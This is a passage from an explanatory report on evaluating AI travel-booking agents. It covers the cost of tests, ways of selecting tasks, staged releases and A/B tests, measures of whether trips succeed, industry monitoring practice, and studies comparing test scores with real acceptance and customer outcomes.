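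People therefore still have to check generated tasks, and the cost depends on their time. If a reviewer needs half an hour per task at $100 an hour and keeps two-thirds of the tasks, each usable one costs $75. That is still well below the market range, so generation is probably the best way to reduce the building cost. The company should add some trips based on real requests, because a generator produces only the kinds of problem its designers thought of.

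An inferred back end is cheaper to build, but its extra model calls make every trial more expensive. If they add $0.50 to each trial, 200 full runs of the travel test would cost an extra $75,000, which is more than the three bought sites cost. The method makes most sense for a test the company will run only a few times.

Using a cheaper simulated user is not worth the small saving, because it can change the agent's score. In the travel budget, the simulated user accounts for about a tenth of the running cost, so halving its price saves only 5%. In UserProxyBench, changing the model that played the user moved the same agent's score by up to 15 points.

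### Choosing which tasks to run

A smaller set of tasks can save much more, but the right selection depends on what the tester wants to know. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of selecting tasks on ten agent benchmarks. Grouping tasks by properties such as type and length, then taking some from each group, worked well for estimating an agent's overall score. For GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, this reduced the run from 500 tasks to 100 and the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated score was off by 0.8 points.

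That example is probably favourable. A random sample of 100 of the 500 tasks would have a standard error of about four points, and the category method had the lowest typical error on only five of the ten benchmarks.

When a language model picked the SWE-bench Verified tasks that looked hardest, 53% of them exposed a failure, compared with 27% of randomly selected tasks. Developers can use such a set to find faults quickly, but they shouldn't report its score, because an agent that passes about 73% of all the tasks would appear to pass only 47%.

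Ndzomga's selection of medium-difficulty tasks put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order, even when the agents used an unfamiliar harness, but it predicted their actual scores much less reliably. It also drops the tasks that almost every agent passes, so a company could miss an update that broke something basic, such as cancelling a hotel booking. And it needs results from many earlier agents, which a company with a private test won't have.

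Any partial run can also miss a whole kind of request. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) warns that a reduced test can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks. If none of the selected trips has flexible dates, the score doesn't measure how well the agent serves travellers who need them.

*EarlyEval* (2026) shortens the trials instead. It learns from other agents' records to predict whether a trial will succeed, and stops the trial once the predicted outcome is certain enough. On two benchmarks, this saved 13% to 25% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. For a booking agent, that modest saving doesn't justify the risk of error. Many of the faults that matter occur in the last few steps, when the agent pays twice or misstates the total, and a trial that stops before then can't reveal them.

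For the travel test, a sensible compromise is to run 30 varied trips once each after every change and the full 750 trials before each release. A small run costs about $62, so ten of them before each of twenty releases add about $12,300. Ten full runs per release would cost $308,000 in total. At a 75% success rate, however, 30 trials have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, so the small runs can detect only changes that badly break the agent.

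## Checking that the product delivers to real customers

An agent that passes 80% of its simulated trips may do better or worse with real ones. In trials, human participants have behaved differently from simulated users, and real airlines and hotels also differ from simulated ones. A company therefore needs evidence from real use before it can claim that its agent books the trips people ask for. It can first test the agent with its own staff, then release it to a small share of customers, then run an *A/B test*, which assigns customers at random to one of two versions. After the full release, the company monitors conversations and checks the outcome of each trip once it should be known.

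### Four later moments of success

A state check grades a simulated trip as soon as the agent stops. A real trip can still go wrong weeks later, so the company should define success at several moments. The figures below are invented and start from 1,000 requests for trips like the one from Chicago to Pittsburgh:

| Moment | Where the company looks | What may have gone wrong by then | Trips still successful (invented) |
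|---|---|---|---|
| The airline and hotel have confirmed the booking | Their records | The hotel's system replied "processing" and never made the reservation | 800 |
| The charge is correct | The card payment and the total the traveller approved | The hotel added a tax that the agent had left out | 780 |
| 30 days have passed without a cancellation or complaint | Bookings, support messages, disputed payments | The traveller noticed that the return flight was on the wrong day | 710 |
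| The traveller has checked in | The airline's and hotel's check-in records | The name on the ticket didn't match her ID | 690 |

The company could quote a success rate of 80%, 78%, 71% or 69% for the same trips, so it has to say at which moment it measured success. It should also count correct refusals separately, because they are failures in the table.

Some customers miss confirmed trips for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a moved meeting or an illness. Suppose that when customers book for themselves, 90% of confirmed trips end in a check-in. The company would then expect 720 check-ins from the agent's 800 confirmed trips. There were 690, which leaves a shortfall of 30 unexplained. This comparison is fair only if the two groups of customers are alike, and the most reliable way to make them alike is to assign customers to the groups at random.

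Check-in is the most convincing of the four measures and also the slowest. If a traveller books in June for October, the company waits four months for the result. A team that releases a new version every week has to judge each version by confirmations and charges, then use the check-in records later to see whether those early measures were reliable.

### Releasing the agent in stages

Staff are convenient first testers because the company can easily reimburse them for a wrong ticket. Anthropic used feedback from employees and outside users to develop its coding agent, Claude Code, before it added automated tests. But employees know what the product can do and may word their requests accordingly, so their results are weak evidence of how well it works for ordinary customers.

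Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe the next stage at Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. The bank gives each new version of a support agent 1% to 5% of the traffic and watches the error rate, customer satisfaction and how often the agent hands over to a person. It also treats a change of model as a new version. When the team switched one agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's data before replying. GPT-4.1 had done this without being told, and the team fixed the problem by adding one instruction.

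A small release limits the damage from a bad version but can easily miss a rare fault. If none of the first 300 travellers pays twice, the true rate of double charges could still be about 1%.

An A/B test needs many more customers. Suppose the old version charges the wrong amount on 2% of trips and the new one on 3%. With the same power and false-alarm rate as for simulated tests, the number of trips needed for each version is

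$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98 + 0.03 \times 0.97}{0.01^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

A company with 500 trips a day, split evenly between the old and new versions, would need about 15 days for the test. By then the new version would have charged about 114 travellers the wrong amount, 38 more than the old version would have. A simulated test costs money, but it doesn't charge real travellers the wrong amount.

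The calculation holds only if the company checks every charge. If it relies on complaints, and only one affected traveller in ten complains, the test must compare rates of 0.2% and 0.3%, which requires about 39,000 trips per version and takes five months. A traveller may not complain about a $12 overcharge simply because they never notice it. Anthropic also warns that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed toward severe problems, and that users rarely explain what failed.

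Surveys have the same weakness. For *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), teams at Microsoft asked about 200 of the most active users whether the suggestions in their code editor had improved during a trial. Only 25 replied, of whom three had noticed an improvement and 22 had noticed no difference. Nobody reported a decline, but even if those 25 were typical, which is doubtful, up to 11% of users could have found the suggestions worse.

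The company can reduce the harm by asking the traveller to approve the exact total before every payment and by deciding in advance which results will end the test early. The Microsoft teams stopped A/B tests early for four of their 24 candidate versions, mostly after interim results showed clear declines.

### What Booking.com and Airbnb monitor

Booking.com's AI Trip Planner recommends destinations and hotels and answers questions about topics such as cancellation policies. ZenML's *AI Agent Evaluation Framework for Travel and Accommodation Platform* (2026), a summary of Booking.com's account, explains how the company measures whether the agent completed its tasks. An LLM judge receives the whole conversation, the product's rules and a list of tasks the agent should be able to handle. It identifies what the traveller asked for and decides whether the agent completed each request. The score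 for the conversation is the number of completed tasks divided by the number requested. If a traveller asks for three hotels, the cancellation terms and the distance to the station, and the agent provides only the hotels and the cancellation terms, the score is two-thirds.

The same judge finds and grades the requests, so any request it misses is left out of the calculation, which may raise the score. The judge also sees only the conversation, which is enough to grade recommendations and answers but not bookings.

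Booking.com also compares each agent with simpler systems, from a single prompt to a fixed chain of model calls, and expects the agent to outperform them by enough to justify its cost and delay. The number of customers matters as much as the size of the gain. In ZenML's example, a 1% improvement for a million users is probably worth more than a 20% improvement for 500. If those are percentage points, the first improvement helps 10,000 people and the second helps 100.

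An earlier Booking.com post, republished on the MLOps Community website as *LLM Evaluation* (2025), covers monitoring after release. People first label 500 to 1,000 examples. Developers then adjust a strong model's instructions until its verdicts match the labels closely enough, and repeat the process with a cheaper model, which grades the live system. A dashboard tracks measures such as user frustration and how well the system follows instructions, and software alerts the owners when one changes abnormally. The post covers language models in general and leaves agents for later.

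*Eval-driven development*, by Girme, Miller and colleagues at Airbnb, illustrates a similar routine with a simplified, fictionalised assistant that answers questions about a travel platform's policies. Every day, the team takes 5% of live conversations, removes identifying details, and grades the conversations with code checks and LLM judges. People review what the graders flag, and the team meets weekly to turn new kinds of failure into tests. In the example, the judge of factual accuracy at first agreed with the product manager only 78% of the time, because it marked accurate paraphrases as false. Clearer instructions raised agreement to 88%.

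A team that copies this routine should also have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, to find failures that the judges missed.

### A hands-on test with real airlines

In *Is the airline industry ready for agent-led bookings*, the consultancy Bain describes trying to book flights with AI tools on the websites of several large European and North American airlines and two online travel agencies. The testers used the travel agencies' own plug-ins for AI assistants, agents that operate a browser, and links to airline sites that a model generated from a prompt. They counted a booking as successful if the tool reached the payment page.

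No tool managed this reliably, though attempts through the travel agencies went better than those on airline sites. Browser agents regularly got stuck on date pickers and fare menus. Some repeated the same steps for 10 to 20 minutes, then gave up and sent the user to another site. Other attempts ran into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots), a request for a second proof of identity, or a session timeout.

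Reaching the payment page is a lenient standard because it comes before the first of the four moments in the table above. The brief is undated but was online by June 2026, so newer agents may do better. Its results also combine failures that better software could fix, such as being unable to operate a date picker, with CAPTCHA blocks, where the agent may have done everything right. Bot defences also stopped many of the ClawBench trials on live sites.

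### When the seller's website is the obstacle

To study the seller's part in such failures, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues kept the purchase fixed and varied the merchant. They visited sites in up to three ways:

- with a simple program that identified itself as automated;
- with an automated browser that also identified itself;
- with an ordinary browser on a person's own device, which an AI assistant operated while the person approved each step.

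They assessed four large merchants in detail: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service. For each, they defined one purchase with seven conditions, including the total price and the cancellation terms. They then rated each condition as settled by the merchant's published information, left open by it, or impossible to observe.

The airline, the resort and the hotel refused both self-declared visitors access to the pages with the offers. The ordinary browser could read all three sites, but none of the four merchants' published terms confirmed that the offer met every condition. The airline promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one policy page, but stated on another that part of the fare was not refundable. The resort did not specify the total price, but it stated its cancellation rule exactly. That rule made the offer unsuitable, so an agent could correctly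 decline it without working out the price.

A second, automated assessment covered 330 online merchants, nearly all retailers. Using the self-declared program, it could establish the full price, including tax and shipping, at only 18. The true number is probably higher, because an AI model that audited 192 of the automated verdicts on prices and terms agreed with 62%, and most of the errors it found marked merchants down for missing information that was actually on the page.

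These results don't prove that sites turn agents away because the agents identify themselves. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent no undeclared automated visitors for comparison, and the ordinary browser differed from the others in several ways. Only an AI assistant rated the four detailed cases. There is better evidence that some purchases fail or remain uncertain for reasons that improving the agent's reasoning wouldn't remove.

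A company can separate these causes by having a person attempt a sample of the failed purchases on the same sites soon afterwards. If the person can't find the total price either, the seller's information is at fault. If the person can buy the room but the agent ran into a bot check, the site is blocking this agent but not people. The agent probably caused the remaining failures.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that sites refuse the agent in 150 of 1,000 requests and leave the price unclear in another 50, and that the agent completes 640 of the remaining 800. The agent succeeded in 80% of the cases where it had a fair chance, and developers can use that rate to compare versions. Customers received a trip in 64% of all 1,000 requests, and any claim about the product should use that figure.

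The company should also save the pages the agent based its decision on. In the four detailed cases, the agent's own record was the only evidence of the terms it had seen before it had to commit. If the final bill is higher than expected, the traveller and the company will need that record, even though a hotel could dispute it.

### Would the recipient accept the work?

A trip can meet every written condition even though the traveller would have turned it down, perhaps because the hotel is beside a motorway. The best evidence on how often work that passes its checks is still unacceptable comes from programming, where a project's maintainers routinely decide which changes to accept.

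METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a reported bug in an open-source project and passes if its fix passes the project's automated tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three such projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes and would have rejected about half of those that had passed the tests.

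Maintainers also disagree with one another and reject some human work, so METR included human-written changes for comparison, and the estimate of one-half allows for this noise. The share of passing changes that maintainers would reject ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*. The reasons included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to fix the original problem, according to a summary of METR's study on daily.dev. In the last two cases, the tests had missed a functional error. When the reason was poor code quality, the program may have worked, but the maintainers would have had to work with code that was hard to read or change.

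The agents had one attempt and, unlike a human programmer, couldn't respond to the reviewers, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and later ones may write more acceptable code.

Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* notes that programmers often write tests for one specific change, so the tests can reject other solutions that work equally well. A benchmark score can therefore include work the recipient would refuse and leave out work they would accept. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI recommended that developers stop relying on the benchmark because it was increasingly contaminated, meaning models may have seen its problems in training. Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026,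 grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them.

The figure of one-half doesn't apply to travel, where the conditions are simpler and nobody has to maintain a hotel booking for years. But a company could run the same kind of study cheaply by taking 100 trips that passed its simulated test, showing each one with the original request to people who resemble its customers, and asking whether they would pay for it. If they reject 20, their reasons will show which conditions are missing from the grader. A traveller may not get her money back once her agent has paid, whereas a maintainer can refuse a bad change before it does any harm.

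### Can a test score predict the result of an A/B test?

Two companies have compared scores from their own tests with what happened when customers used the product, and they got different answers.

Nubank found a strong relationship between test results and customer satisfaction for an agent that handles questions about late bank cards. Gupta and colleagues compared a baseline with ten later versions. The baseline could only search help articles and transfer the customer to a person, while later versions could track a delivery and order a replacement card. The two versions that improved most in testing, with failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower, also had the largest gain in customer satisfaction, 37 points. Customer satisfaction hardly rose for a version that showed little improvement in testing.

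Sending difficult customers to staff can raise an agent's satisfaction score, but that doesn't seem to explain this gain, because the share of customers who needed no human help also rose, by 29 points. The size of the gain was harder to predict from test results. Satisfaction rose by 40 points for Nubank's debt agent, whose failures in testing fell by only 3.5 points, but by 4.5 points for its credit-limit agent, where two kinds of failure fell by 15 and 11 points.

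In the Copilot study, the Microsoft teams looked for the same relationship among 20 versions of their model that had completed A/B tests. None of the correlations between test scores and results with users was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Most comparisons included only eight to ten versions, so the study could have missed a real relationship. The teams had also screened the versions with some of the same tests, so the weakest ones never reached users.

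Much of the disagreement is probably due to how much the compared versions differed. An agent that can order a new card is clearly more useful than one that can only quote help articles, and almost any sensible test would detect that. The Copilot versions were much more alike. Copilot's job is also different, because suggesting small edits while a programmer types is not the same as completing a delegated task.

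The Copilot results also suggest how much can depend on the software around the model. When the teams changed only the model, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the old system. After the teams also made four changes to how the editor handled and displayed the new model's suggestions, users dismissed 10% fewer than with the old system. Neither result is conclusive, given how many measures the teams examined. A travel agent's results could similarly differ between a version of the app that shows the total price beside each hotel and one that shows it only at the end.

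Early signs of success can also mislead. In the A/B test that changed only the model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, but 12% less of the accepted text was still in their files five minutes later. Shorter suggestions could explain part of that drop. Nubank's satisfaction survey can mislead in a similar way, because customers receive it immediately after the conversation, before a replacement card could arrive.

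A simulated test is a good way for a travel company to reject bad versions of its agent and detect large improvements. If two versions score within a few points of each other, the company needs an A/B test to choose between them, and it should keep counting outcomes until the travellers have checked in.
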